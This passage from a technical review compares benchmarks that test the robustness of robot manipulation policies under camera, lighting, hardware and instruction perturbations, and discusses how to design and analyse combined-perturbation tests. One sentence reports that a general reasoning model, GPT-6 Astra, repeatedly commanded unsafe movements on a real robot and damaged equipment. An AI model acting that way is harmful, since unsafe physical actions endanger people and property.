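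The newer policies do better on every factor, but the gains are uneven. Changes in lighting are barely a problem now. With a changed starting pose, the best success rate rose from 50.3% to 75.1%. With a moved camera, the average success rate doubled, but the best rose only from 66.4% to 72.7%. The average doubled mainly because four of the ten older policies succeeded less than 5% of the time, and no newer policy does that badly.

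Wang and colleagues explain the pattern with geometry. Brightening a lamp leaves every object in the same place in the image. Turning the camera shifts the whole image, so a movement that used to end at the cup now ends beside it. Changing the starting pose doesn't move the camera, but it puts the arm somewhere it rarely was during the demonstrations.

The layout results support the same conclusion. Fei and colleagues separated the effect of adding objects to the table from that of moving the target object. Extra objects only slightly reduced the performance of several policies, including π0 and UniVLA, but moving the target reduced it greatly. This agrees with what Ide and colleagues saw when they moved X-VLA's target by a few centimetres. These policies can ignore clutter, but they have partly learned to reach for a location instead of an object.

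A policy's rank on standard LIBERO is a poor guide to its rank under perturbation. Of the six newer policies, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest unperturbed score (98.1%) but came fifth over the six non-language factors (73.9%). π0.5 had the lowest unperturbed score (96.5%) and came first over those factors (85.3%). Wang and colleagues regard only π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM as fit for strict comparison, because they have not yet fully confirmed that their runs of the other three match the official procedure. Even among those three, the order changes: GR00T-N1.7 leads π0.5 by 1.4 points without perturbations and trails it by 10 points with them. Such changes are unsurprising because the six unperturbed scores are within 1.6 points of each other.

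### Faults in the robot's own set-up

LIBERO-RIG covers the hardware faults that LIBERO-Plus mostly leaves out. Cui and colleagues ran nine policies for 881,500 episodes, 500 per condition. For the eight policies that completed all four task groups, the average success rate was 93.2% without faults and 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at the five severity levels. The average stayed within 5% of the fault-free rate only at the first level, where the camera turns by 2 degrees, and was 9% lower at the second.

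The most harmful fault depends on the level. At level 3, it was moving the fixed camera 20 degrees around the workspace, which lowered average success to 44.8%. The most harmful faults at levels 4 and 5 were both latent. At level 4, running the control loop at 5 Hz instead of 20 Hz lowered average success to 15.3%, and at level 5, rotating every command by 25 degrees lowered it to 27.9%.

The averages also hide very different sensitivity profiles. Each perturbed figure below is a mean over all five levels.

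| Policy | No fault | Fixed camera moved | Wrist camera moved | Commands rotated | Wrong control rate | Noise in reported hand pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 74.2% | 67.4% | 75.1% | 84.6% | 96.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3% | 77.4% | 88.4% | 78.1% | 41.9% | 97.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6% | 59.0% | 73.0% | 67.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 29.5% | 82.3% | 96.8% | 55.7% | 92.7% |
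| NORA | 83.8% | 11.6% | 84.0% | 46.0% | 59.9% | 83.8% |

X-VLA has the best score without faults but only the sixth-best average over the eleven factors. It is very sensitive to perturbations of the fixed camera, while rotated commands barely affect it. Cui and colleagues link this robustness to rotation to the form of its output. Most of the other policies output small displacements, such as "2 cm to the left", and if the arm executes each of them at a slight angle, the errors add up. X-VLA outputs a target position for the hand. The arm sets off at the wrong angle, but the target does not move, so each further step closes part of the remaining gap. X-VLA also differs from the other policies in its training data and in how many actions it predicts at once, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

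A technician can read tolerances from these profiles. If the lowest acceptable success rate is 80%, π0.5 tolerates a camera turn of 15 degrees and a command rotation of 10 degrees. X-VLA tolerates only 2 degrees of camera turn but at least 25 degrees of command rotation. The panel for the packing station includes both factors, and the two policies would rank in opposite orders on them.

### Severity curves in LIBERO-MOR

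Chen and colleagues ran seven policies on LIBERO-MOR for 93,800 episodes. Unperturbed success ranged from 79.0% to 97.0%, and average success over the 22 perturbations ranged from 39.7% to 62.7%. The perturbations changed the policies' ranking here too. AVA-VLA scored one point higher than CogACT without perturbations but almost nine points lower on average with them (49.7% against 58.3%).

The results for barely visible perturbations suggest that a fault shared by all the perturbed runs may have inflated these drops. The fault could be the time limit. Chen and colleagues stop every episode after 220 steps, the limit that Cui and colleagues use for the short tasks in the Spatial group. A quarter of the tasks belong to the Long group and may need more time. If the limit had somehow applied only to the perturbed runs, it could have lowered their success rates by up to 25 points by itself. But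 this explanation is only a guess, because the limit should then also have affected the runs with five distracting objects on the table, where π0.5 succeeded in 93% of episodes.

Comparing the levels of one perturbation with each other is safer, since a shared fault should affect them about equally. As motion blur increased, π0.5's success rate fell from 65.0% to 34.5% to 0.5%, while TBD-VLA, another VLA model, stayed between 64.5% and 66.5%. Every policy got worse as commands arrived later. When an irrelevant clause was added to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA succeeded in at most 1.5% of episodes even at the mildest level, and the other five policies kept roughly 60% to 73% of their normal success rates.

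A panel designer can use the shape of the curve to choose which levels to run. Testing motion blur only at the mildest level would have made π0.5 and TBD-VLA look equal. The added clause already separates the policies at its mildest level, so stronger levels add nothing.

### Policies driven by general reasoning models

A general reasoning model can control a robot without learning movements from demonstrations. It takes camera images as input, reasons in words and outputs the next gripper position. Conventional software then moves the arm there before the model receives new images.

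*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* used reinforcement learning on LIBERO to train Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights, to work in this way. The model succeeds in 74.4% of standard episodes, compared with 96.9% for π0.5. On LIBERO-Plus, the two lose about the same amount, 12.2 and 11.2 points. On LIBERO-Pro, another perturbed version of LIBERO that also changes goals and object positions, the reasoning model loses 12.3 points and π0.5 loses 43.6. The π0.5 figures come from earlier papers, so a difference of a point or two isn't meaningful, but the 31-point difference on LIBERO-Pro is too large to dismiss.

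According to the paper, π0.5 holds up as long as the movement it learned is still correct and fails when the movement has to change. This explains most of the results, but not those for an unfamiliar starting pose. That pose demands a different movement, yet the reasoning model lost 36.5 points, its largest drop on any LIBERO-Plus factor, while π0.5 lost about 21 in the runs by Wang and colleagues. One possible reason is that the reasoning model outputs one position at a time and keeps its earlier reasoning in a context of limited length. Even without perturbations, 33% of its episodes in the Long group end because that context is full. An arm that starts in an awkward pose may need more moves than the context has room for.

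For such policies, the amount of reasoning is a test condition, and a panel can't be reproduced unless testers fix and report it. The trained model's success on standard LIBERO falls from 74.4% to 21.9% when testers set it to reason briefly. In the same tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6% at its maximum setting and 49.3% at medium.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for a robot with two arms. Astra's average success rate was 22.5%, higher than that of any of the 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard. It succeeded in 31.0% of open-ended tasks, compared with 2.1% for DM0.5, the best specialised policy overall, but in only 4.0% of tasks that need precision, compared with 16.8% for DM0.5. GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.9% with the same interface, so the interface alone doesn't explain Astra's result.

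The evaluation also included a small perturbation test. Astra had to pick up a named object in eight layouts it had already solved, with one attempt per layout in each condition.

| Condition | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Images upside down | 8 |
| Images mirrored left to right | 6 |
| Main camera removed | 6 |
| Only the right wrist camera left | 3 |
| Random error averaging 10 cm added to every movement | 3 |
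| Signs of all position coordinates reversed | 4 |

These changes are far more drastic than anything in LIBERO-Plus, and it is remarkable that Astra succeeded at all with upside-down images or reversed coordinates. In one episode with reversed coordinates, it wrote that it had forward and back the wrong way round, and it later completed the task. There were too few episodes to support finer conclusions. Astra normally solves this task in 84% of episodes. If that were its true rate on these eight layouts, it would fail two or more of them about 37% of the time without any perturbation, so a result of six out of eight shows very little. The test also can't show that Astra is more robust than specialised policies, because none of them were tested this way.

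Success rates also don't measure whether the attempts were safe. The team stopped its tests on a real robot after Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though no one was hurt.

### When an unchanged score means that the policy ignores the input

A policy may keep its score under a perturbation because it handles the change, never receives the disturbed input, or receives it but hardly uses it. The success rate is the same in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires another measurement.

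Cui and colleagues give a simple one for noise in the reported position of the robot's hand. At the first step of an episode, the images are identical with and without the noise, so any difference in the policy's first action must come from the corrupted numbers. Write o for the images and instruction, z for the true reading and z̃ for the noisy one. The measure is then

$$\delta=\lVert \pi(o,\tilde z)-\pi(o,z)\rVert$$

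At the strongest level, with noise of 5 cm and 8 degrees, δ was 0.436 for X-VLA. For OpenVLA-OFT it was 0.023, about 7% of the size of a typical action. For π0.5 it was 0.019, no more than the random variation between two runs with the same input. X-VLA was the only policy whose success fell clearly, by 19.9 points. The others kept their scores because they located the arm from the images, whether or not they received the reading.

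Errors in the reading of the hand's position can still cause failures, because the controller that carries out the policy's commands also uses that reading. In LIBERO-RIG's main test, the controller still received the true value. Cui and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they fed the same noise to the controller of OpenVLA-OFT's robot. With 2 cm of noise, success was 96.0% when only the policy received the false value and 47.0% when the controller did. With 5 mm of noise in the controller, success was still 98.0%. The control used one policy and one group of tasks, with 100 episodes for each amount of noise. On a real robot, a faulty joint sensor would give both the policy and the controller false readings, so the main test understates the damage.

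LIBERO-MOR appears to contradict the finding that the policies barely use the reading. Noise in the reported hand pose was the second most harmful of its 22 perturbations, after objects blocking the camera's view. But LIBERO-MOR also tested replacing the arm-state readings with zeros, and those results are hard to reconcile with the noise results. The table shows both at the strongest level.

| Policy | Readings replaced by zeros | Hand-pose noise of 5 cm and 15° |
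|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70.5% | 31.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 64.5% | 16.5% |
| UniVLA | 55.0% | 11.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.5% | 11.5% |
| TBD-VLA | 0.5% | 32.5% |

π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 and UniVLA do about as well without the readings as under LIBERO-MOR's mildest perturbations, so they do not seem to need them. It is strange, then, that noise in one of the readings should ruin their performance. A policy might cope with zeros because they are obviously wrong and still be misled by a plausible false position. The likelier explanation is that the noise also affected how the arm moved, as it did when Cui and colleagues fed it to the controller. Measuring δ would settle the question. Until someone does, the LIBERO-MOR result should not count as evidence that these policies depend on the reported hand pose.

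#### Instructions

Rewording the instruction did relatively little harm to the older policies on LIBERO-Plus, and Fei and colleagues suspected that the policies weren't using the instruction. When they left it empty, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed on the Object tasks and fell substantially only on the Long tasks. Next they changed the goal, for example by asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where training had always asked for the alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robot often still fetched the soup. This control run shows that the apparent tolerance for new wording came from a fixed link between scene and movement, though changing the goal would not be a fair condition in a panel.

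π0.5 has a similar weakness. On LIBERO-Pro, it succeeded in 95.8% of episodes with reworded instructions and in 0.75% when the instruction asked for a different task in a familiar scene. The reasoning model trained on LIBERO scored 73.3% and 57.4%. A panel that tested only rewording would have favoured π0.5 by more than 20 points.

Still, the text does affect how these policies move, since an extra clause was enough to bring OpenVLA-OFT down to 0.5% in LIBERO-MOR. Wang and colleagues also ran the six newer policies on LIBERO-Para, a larger collection of paraphrases. Their average success was 70.9%, compared with 84.3% on the rewordings in LIBERO-Plus. FastWAM's success on LIBERO-Para was only 51.2%. Cosmos Policy ranked second of the six on LIBERO-Plus's rewordings but fifth on LIBERO-Para. So a policy can be unable to follow a new instruction and still fail because of an unusual phrase.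 For the packing station, the designers should collect phrases that the operators type, and add a control run with two different cups in which the instruction names the cup that the robot doesn't usually pack.

#### Cameras

Fei and colleagues used black images to find out why light changes barely affected some policies. Success fell almost to zero when every camera was blacked out, so the policies did rely on camera images. When only the fixed camera was blacked out, three of the policies that had tolerated light changes still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. The wrist camera was supplying much of the visual information they needed, and its close view of the gripper and the object changes less when the room's lighting changes.

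Results from a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera support this. With new backgrounds, the two versions succeed about equally often (92.4% of episodes with the wrist camera and 92.5% without). When the fixed camera moves, the version with a wrist camera succeeds in 59.7% of episodes and the version without one in 16.8%. When the lighting changes, the success rates are 85.8% and 68.2%.

A policy that relies on the wrist camera can then fail when that camera moves. π0.5 has the best overall average on LIBERO-RIG, but its average with a displaced wrist camera, 67.4%, is the lowest of the eight policies. NORA scores 84.0% on the same factor because it doesn't use that camera. The packing station has a wrist camera, but its draft panel turns only the fixed one. The designers should add the wrist camera's mount to the panel, or at least write down why they left it out.

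### Finding the cause of a large drop

Control runs can also show why a policy fails. When the control loop ran at 5 Hz instead of 20 Hz, OpenVLA-OFT kept about 10% of its normal success. The slower loop gives the policy fewer decisions before time runs out and makes the robot act for longer between images. Cui and colleagues separated these effects by changing one at a time. Giving the policy four times as long raised success to 21% of normal. When they instead cut the number of actions between images from eight to two, so that new images arrived as often as usual, success rose to 80%.

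The cause is overshoot. At 20 Hz, the arm completes only about 17% of a commanded displacement before the next command arrives, so policies learn to command large displacements. At 5 Hz, it completes about 64%. When Cui and colleagues replayed the same sequence of eight actions, the hand travelled 4.8 cm at 20 Hz and 17.4 cm at 5 Hz. OpenVLA-OFT didn't process a new observation until the sequence had ended, when the hand was already far past its target.

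The same fault had a different main cause in π0.5, which already took new images more often. The time limit accounted for about 61% of its loss. Its apparent tolerance for fast control loops also depended on frequent images. At 100 Hz it succeeded in 92.9% of episodes, but in only 49.0% when the researchers made it finish each full sequence of actions before taking a new image. A tester who saw only the success rates would not know whether to allow more time or take more images.

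### Where in the task the policy fails

A success rate treats an arm that never finds the cup like one that drops it above the carton. Recording the stages of the task separates them. If a task has K stages that the robot must complete in order, its success rate is a product:

$$s=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(\text{stage } k \text{ completed}\mid \text{all earlier stages completed})$$

The factor that falls under a perturbation shows where the failures begin. Policy A at the packing station succeeds 50% of the time with a turned camera, and Policy B succeeds 45% with delayed commands. The invented counts below show how differently the two policies could be failing despite their similar success rates.

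| Stage completed, out of 100 episodes | Policy A, camera turned | Policy B, commands delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand reaches the cup | 56 | 97 |
| Cup lifted | 53 | 60 |
| Cup carried to the carton | 52 | 49 |
| Cup standing in the carton | 50 | 45 |

Policy A usually fails to find the cup, but once the gripper reaches it, the policy completes the task nearly nine times out of ten. Policy B finds the cup but then closes the gripper at the wrong moment.

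Recording the stage at which a policy fails can help identify the cause. In one LIBERO-RIG task, the robot puts a mug into a microwave. With enlarged gripper pads, no policy succeeded more than twice in 22 attempts. Cui and colleagues examined the contacts and found that the gripper grasped the mug, but the wider pads held it less firmly and it fell on the way.

Awarding points for partial progress, as RoboDojo does, takes less work. GPT-6 Astra completed 2% of its attempts to build a tower but earned 16.4 points out of 100, so it often got part of the way. However, the average doesn't show where the attempts ended, because many attempts that stop after the first block can produce the same score as a few that almost finish.

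The number of stages also matters because each stage is another chance to fail. All eight policies tested on the full LIBERO-RIG benchmark did worse on the Long tasks than on the other three groups. At level 3, the gap ranged from 5 points for X-VLA to 18 for NORA. Several policies already found the Long tasks harder without any fault, so the number of stages explains only part of the gap.

### Changed behaviour in successful episodes

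A perturbation can make a policy perform worse even when it still completes the task. *Is Success All You Need?* shows two successful episodes in which π0.5 puts a bowl on a plate. In the unperturbed episode, it places the bowl directly. With a changed camera angle, it drops the bowl and has to pick it up again before placing it. At a station that packs glass, a drop like that could break the product.

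The study measures how long each successful episode takes, how far the hand and the joints travel, how much the gripper opens and closes, and how jerky the movement is. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. If x_t is the hand's position at step t, Δt the time between steps and T the number of recorded positions, the mean jerk is

$$J=\frac{1}{T-3}\sum_{t=1}^{T-3}\left\lVert\frac{x_{t+3}-3x_{t+2}+3x_{t+1}-x_t}{(\Delta t)^3}\right\rVert$$

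High jerk strains the robot's joints and can unsettle people working beside it. For each task, the researchers calculate the percentage by which each measure's average changes from unperturbed to perturbed successes. They then take the median over the ten tasks in a group, so that one odd task can't dominate the result. They also check whether the movements vary more from one success to the next.

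They applied these measures to π0.5 and VLANeXt on all four groups of LIBERO tasks under LIBERO-Plus's seven perturbations, and to OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial group. In some cases, two policies had similar success rates under the same perturbation, but their successful movements changed by very different amounts. They chose policies that succeed often enough to supply many successful episodes, so the results don't describe policies that fail most of the time.

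Looking only at successes also introduces a bias. Suppose a turned camera makes the robot fail whenever the cup stands near the edge of the tray. The successes will then come from easier positions, and the average movement may look as smooth as before or smoother. To reduce this bias, testers can compare each perturbed success with an unperturbed success from the same starting position. They can also count drops, collisions and repeated grasps in every episode, including failures. At the packing station, the scoring rule could record "packed after a drop" as a separate outcome, so that the operator could decide whether such a cup may still be sold.

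## Combining perturbations and measuring interactions

A panel that changes one factor at a time can pass a policy that fails when two ordinary changes coincide. Suppose the gripper at the packing station can be 2 cm off centre and still pick up the cup. A turned camera and a wrong mounting angle each shift the hand 1.5 cm to one side, so the policy passes both single tests. When both changes are present, the hand lands 3 cm off centre and misses the cup if the errors point the same way, but the errors cancel if they point in opposite directions.

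Two perturbations interact when their combined effect differs from what we would expect from their separate effects. To measure interactions, testers have to decide which combinations to run and, just as importantly, how to calculate the expected combined effect.

### Which combinations to run

With the wrist camera's mount added, the station's panel has seven factors. Suppose each has two settings, nominal and one perturbed level.

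| Design | Conditions | What it can estimate | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 8 | The drop from each factor while the others stay nominal | Any interaction |
| Pairwise covering array | 6 | Success in six mixed conditions | The effect of any single factor or pair |
| Standard fraction | 16 | The average effect of each factor; interactions in groups of three pairs | Which pair in a group interacts |
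| All singles and all pairs | 29 | Every pair's interaction while the other five stay nominal | Effects that need three or more changes |
| Full factorial | 128 | Every effect and interaction | – |

A full factorial design runs all 2⁷ = 128 combinations. A fractional factorial design runs a chosen part of them. To build the 16-condition version, write −1 for a nominal setting and +1 for a perturbed one, and run all 16 combinations of the two cameras, the light and the tray. Three rules then fix the remaining factors:

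$$x_{\text{delay}}=x_{\text{fixed}}\,x_{\text{wrist}}\,x_{\text{light}},\quad x_{\text{rotation}}=x_{\text{wrist}}\,x_{\text{light}}\,x_{\text{tray}},\quad x_{\text{wording}}=x_{\text{fixed}}\,x_{\text{light}}\,x_{\text{tray}}$$

Each factor is now perturbed in eight conditions and nominal in the other eight, so every episode helps to estimate all seven average effects. The price is that some interactions become indistinguishable. Multiplying out the rules gives

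$$x_{\text{fixed}}\,x_{\text{wrist}}=x_{\text{light}}\,x_{\text{delay}}=x_{\text{rotation}}\,x_{\text{wording}}$$

An apparent interaction between the two cameras could equally be an interaction between light and delay, or between rotation and wording. The 21 pairs fall into seven such groups of three. An engineer may find one pair in a group far more plausible than the others, but only further runs can confirm it. The estimates of average effects are also reliable only if three-way interactions are small.

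A covering array has a more modest aim. For any two factors, each combination of their settings must appear at least once. Six conditions are enough here:

| Condition | Fixed camera | Wrist camera | Light | Tray | Delay | Rotation | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | changed | changed | changed | changed | – | – | – |
| 3 | changed | changed | – | – | changed | changed | – |
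| 4 | – | – | changed | changed | changed | – | changed |
| 5 | changed | – | changed | – | – | changed | changed |
| 6 | – | changed | – | changed | changed | changed | changed |

Each factor changes in three of conditions 2 to 6, and no two factors change in the same three. Two different sets of three out of five must overlap, and neither can contain the other, so any two factors change together at least once and each changes at least once without the other. Both are nominal in condition 1. Five conditions would be enough to test all four combinations for every pair of at most four factors.

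The saving grows with the number of settings. The station's original panel has 4,096 combinations. A pairwise array for it needs at least 16 conditions, because any two factors with four settings each have 16 pairs, and good arrays need only a few more. *OGAM* (2026) applies the method to instructions for VLA models, using pairwise coverage of actions, objects and destinations to cut 234 candidate instructions to 90.

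The method and its main justification come from software testing. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures. It also recommends adding random tests, since some faults appear only when more inputs coincide. Robot policies are harder to test this way. A software bug usually appears every time its trigger does, but a policy may fail in a third of episodes, so running a combination once shows little. *TestifAI* (2026) also points out that covering arrays don't model how interactions affect behaviour. If a policy does badly in condition 4, the cause may be any of the four changes in that condition, any of the six pairs among them, or a larger combination. One factor that causes severe failures can spoil three of the five perturbed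 conditions and hide other problems in them, so it makes sense to test each factor alone first.

The guarantee also depends on how designers define the factors. Continuous factors such as camera angle must first be divided into levels, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes, and the array covers only the levels chosen. *M³-Test* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, describes a subtler choice: whether to treat the type and strength of a change as one factor or two. Suppose there are three types of image change and three types of text change, each at three strengths. If each combination of type and strength is one value, there are two factors with nine values each, and pairwise coverage takes all 81 combinations. If type and strength are separate factors, there are four factors with three values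 each, and nine tests suffice. Both suites have full pairwise coverage of their factors, but the smaller one may never combine strong blur with a badly garbled instruction.

### What "no interaction" means

Write s₀₀ for the nominal success rate, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates under each perturbation alone, and s₁₁ for the rate under both. Take s₀₀ = 0.95, s₁₀ = 0.60, s₀₁ = 0.70 and s₁₁ = 0.35. Whether these perturbations interact depends on the scale:

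| Scale | Rule for predicting s₁₁ | Prediction | Interaction, given 35% observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | s₁₀ + s₀₁ − s₀₀ | 35.0% | None |
| Multiplicative | s₁₀ · s₀₁ / s₀₀ | 44.2% | Negative |
| Odds | As multiplicative, with s/(1 − s) in place of s | 15.6% | Positive |
| Harder factor alone | The smaller of s₁₀ and s₀₁ | 60.0% | Negative |

Three of these rules correspond to simple mechanisms. Drops add if the two perturbations spoil different episodes, for example if the turned camera ruins only cups at the left edge of the tray and the delay ruins only cups at the right. Retention ratios multiply if each perturbation independently affects a separate stage, for example if the camera makes the hand miss more often and the delay makes it drop more of the cups it reaches. If both perturbations spoil the same episodes, the combined success rate equals the rate under the harder one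 alone. The odds scale corresponds to no similarly simple mechanism, but logistic regression, a standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, uses it by default. An analyst who fits such a model to these four numbers would report that the perturbations partly offset each other.

### The compositionality gap in LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues tested pairs of perturbations and summarised each pair with a "compositionality gap", the covariance between the two perturbations among successful episodes. They calculate it as if all four conditions (neither perturbation, each one alone, and both) had equal numbers of episodes. If the perturbations don't interact, the first should be equally common among successes with and without the second, so the gap should be zero.

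Let S = s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁. Then a share s₁₁/S of the successes has both perturbations, (s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S has the first, and (s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S has the second. So

$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}}{S}-\frac{(s_{10}+s_{11})(s_{01}+s_{11})}{S^2}=\frac{s_{11}S-(s_{10}+s_{11})(s_{01}+s_{11})}{S^2}$$

When the numerator is multiplied out, the terms s₁₁s₁₀, s₁₁s₀₁ and s₁₁² cancel, which leaves

$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}}{S^2}$$

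S² is always positive, so the gap has the same sign as its numerator, s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁. The gap therefore tests for interaction on the multiplicative scale. In the example above, the numerator is 0.3325 − 0.42 = −0.0875 and S is 2.60, so the gap is −0.013 even though the drops add exactly.

Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT under six perturbations, singly and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 trials each. They report a consistently negative gap. In their chi-square tests, 12 of the 15 pairs were significant at the 0.05 level, and the other three all involved light. The sign is robust because the joint success rate in every pair is lower than the product s₁₀s₀₁, so the gap would be negative even if the policy never failed under nominal conditions.

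On the additive scale the consistency disappears. With the paper's nominal rate of 97.1%, eight of the 15 pairs do better than the additive prediction and seven do worse. These five show the range:

| Perturbations | Observed together | Additive prediction | Multiplicative prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and starting pose | 19.1% | −0.7% | 23.1% |
| Layout and camera | 36.0% | 32.0% | 42.3% |
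| Layout and light | 57.2% | 56.8% | 60.7% |
| Background and camera | 37.7% | 46.0% | 50.6% |
| Background and noise | 51.1% | 60.2% | 63.1% |

The first row shows the weakness of adding drops. When both drops are large, the prediction can fall below zero, so any real policy will seem to do better than expected. The last two rows are more worrying for a tester, because the policy does worse under the combination than either rule predicts. The drop from new backgrounds alone is only about 11 points for this policy, so a single-factor panel would give little warning of the combined effect.

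Fei and colleagues attribute the negative gaps to entangled representations inside the model. That may be right, but the gaps don't establish it, because two position errors that together exceed the gripper's tolerance would also produce a negative gap.

### Additive effects on a real arm?

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, appear to have reached the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned π0 on three tabletop tasks and ran it on a real arm in 2,331 combinations of object position, table height and camera viewpoint. Moving several of these factors to unfamiliar values at once lowered performance by roughly the sum of the losses from moving each one alone.

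Part of the disagreement is certainly a matter of scale, because Fei and colleagues tested whether the effects of perturbations multiply, while Liao and colleagues tested whether they add. A pair that satisfies one rule will generally violate the other. In LIBERO-Plus, the pair closest to the real-arm experiment, layout and camera, is within 4 points of the additive prediction, so someone comparing bars on a chart could fairly call it roughly additive too.

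The two teams also measured different things. Liao and colleagues graded progress instead of counting successes. In the task of picking up a blue block, a grasp earns 2 points, touching the block earns 1.5 and coming within 5 cm earns 1. Suppose the robot always grasps the block when nothing is perturbed, only touches it under either perturbation alone, and only comes within 5 cm under both. Each perturbation alone lowers the score by 0.5 and both together lower it by 1, so their effects on the score are additive. Their effects on the success rate are not, because either perturbation alone lowers it from 100% to 0%, and adding the other can't lower it further.

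Nor is the additive finding secure on its own terms. Liao and colleagues describe it as approximate and give no formal test. Another of their results, from the task of putting a green block in a pot, points the other way. These are mean scores out of 6 over half of the table:

| | Camera at the back | Camera on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Table height 3 inches | 4.06 | 3.83 |
| Table height 1 inch | 3.43 | 1.00 |

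Lowering the table reduces the score by 0.63 points with one camera position and by 2.83 with the other. Adding the two effects gives a prediction of 3.20 for the bottom right cell, and multiplying them gives 3.24, so neither method accounts for the observed score. Both heights and both camera positions occurred in the demonstrations, so the result doesn't directly contradict a claim about unfamiliar values. But it shows a strong interaction on the same arm, in conditions the policy had been trained on.

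The remaining differences are in the factors and the setting. Liao and colleagues didn't vary background or image noise, which are part of the worst combinations in LIBERO-Plus. The studies also differ in policy, training data and whether the robot was real, and comparing only two studies can't isolate the effect of each difference. Liao and colleagues could settle the question of scale with their existing trials by counting only full scores as successes and publishing the four rates for each pair.

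An older result does conflict with LIBERO-Plus whatever the scale. Xie and colleagues compared each pair of factors with the harder factor alone. In simulation, 16 of 21 pairs were within 6% of the harder factor, and they concluded that researchers can study factors individually. On a real robot, success was 52.8% with a new table texture, 55.6% when a new background was added, and 50.0% when new distracting objects were added instead. If each figure comes from 36 trials, as the percentages suggest, each addition changed the number of successes by only one. In LIBERO-Plus, the same comparison puts every pair 18% to 51% below its harder factor. The most likely reason is that Xie and colleagues used more varied training data. Their simulated policies had seen at least five environments in which the factors varied, and their real-robot data contained many backgrounds, whereas the standard LIBERO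 demonstrations vary little. Their conclusion shouldn't be applied to a policy trained at a single station.

### Individual episodes that change outcome

All these comparisons use average success rates. Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tracked individual episodes instead in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CTRL, perturbs the camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, execution of commands and wording of the instruction. For each of 400 combinations of task and starting state, they applied each perturbation alone and then all six together at the same values. They repeated this at three severity levels for six policies.

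An "emergent failure" is a case that succeeds under each perturbation alone and fails under all six. A "compensated success" fails under at least one alone and succeeds under all six. If R_e and R_c are the shares of cases of each kind, the average sees only their difference:

$$s_{\text{all six}}-s_{\text{every single}}=R_c-R_e$$

where s_every single is the share of cases that succeed in all six single tests. For OpenVLA-OFT at the middle level, R_e was 13.5% and R_c was 13.75%. The average moved by a quarter of a point while more than a quarter of the cases changed outcome. In other conditions one direction dominates. For VLA-JEPA at the mildest level, three quarters of the failures under the combined perturbation were emergent. No single-factor test would have flagged those cases.

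If a policy chooses actions partly at random, some of these results may be due to chance. Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time in every condition, combined or not, so the perturbations don't interact. It would pass all six single tests in 0.95⁶ = 73.5% of cases. By chance alone, 0.265 × 0.95 = 25% of cases would then be compensated successes and about 4% would be emergent failures. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests with new seeds for the three policies of this kind, including π0.5 and VLA-JEPA, and found that both rates stayed within 3 points, but chance would produce stable rates too. A better control would be to run the combined condition twice and count how many cases change between the runs. OpenVLA-OFT is not one of the randomised policies, so its 27% is stronger evidence.

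Once the single-perturbation tests exist, the method needs only one more condition per severity level. It cannot show which of the six perturbations are responsible. It is also less informative when a policy's success rate is close to zero, as with PredVLA, a very small model whose performance collapses when the instruction is reworded. PredVLA succeeded in at most 1.2% of combined tests.

### Benchmarks that add changes in layers

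Some benchmarks test combinations of perturbations without first testing each one alone. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems, adds changes cumulatively over five levels. Level 1 shifts objects slightly and level 2 shifts them further. Level 3 rearranges the scene, level 4 changes the objects' appearance and introduces unfamiliar ones, and level 5 rewords the instruction. The average success rate of five policies falls from 39.4% at level 1 to 29.6%, 17.0%, 11.5% and 8.2% at levels 2 to 5.

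This measures how policies cope as difficulties accumulate, but it cannot measure interactions, because no condition contains, for example, the rewording alone. The size of the loss at each step is also ambiguous. The benchmark's paper calls the loss from rewording modest, at 3.3 points, compared with 9.8 points for the larger shifts at level 2. But few successes were left when the instruction was reworded. As a share of the successes remaining before each step, rewording removed 28% and the larger shifts 25%. If the instruction had been reworded first, rewording might have looked like the more serious problem.

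*LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses three presets that combine perturbations for a simulated humanoid robot doing household tasks. The low preset changes textures and lighting. The middle one also changes the camera and how materials reflect light, and the high one adds distracting objects, lens distortion and a different robot colour. Each perturbed episode reuses the random starting state of its unperturbed counterpart. On single-skill tasks, the policies XR-1 and DM0.5 score 90.0% and 89.3% under the low preset, and 70.5% and 83.0% under the high preset. XR-1's 15-point loss between the middle and high presets could come from any of the three additions or from their combination. Testing three more conditions, each adding one of these changes to the middle preset, would narrow down the cause.

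### Combinations at the packing station

The station's designers can begin with the single-factor tests and then, for each level, add one condition that changes all seven factors together. If the policy does much worse in these conditions than expected from the single-factor tests, the designers can test pairs of factors next. Each pair requires only one more condition, since they will already have measured the nominal and single-factor conditions.

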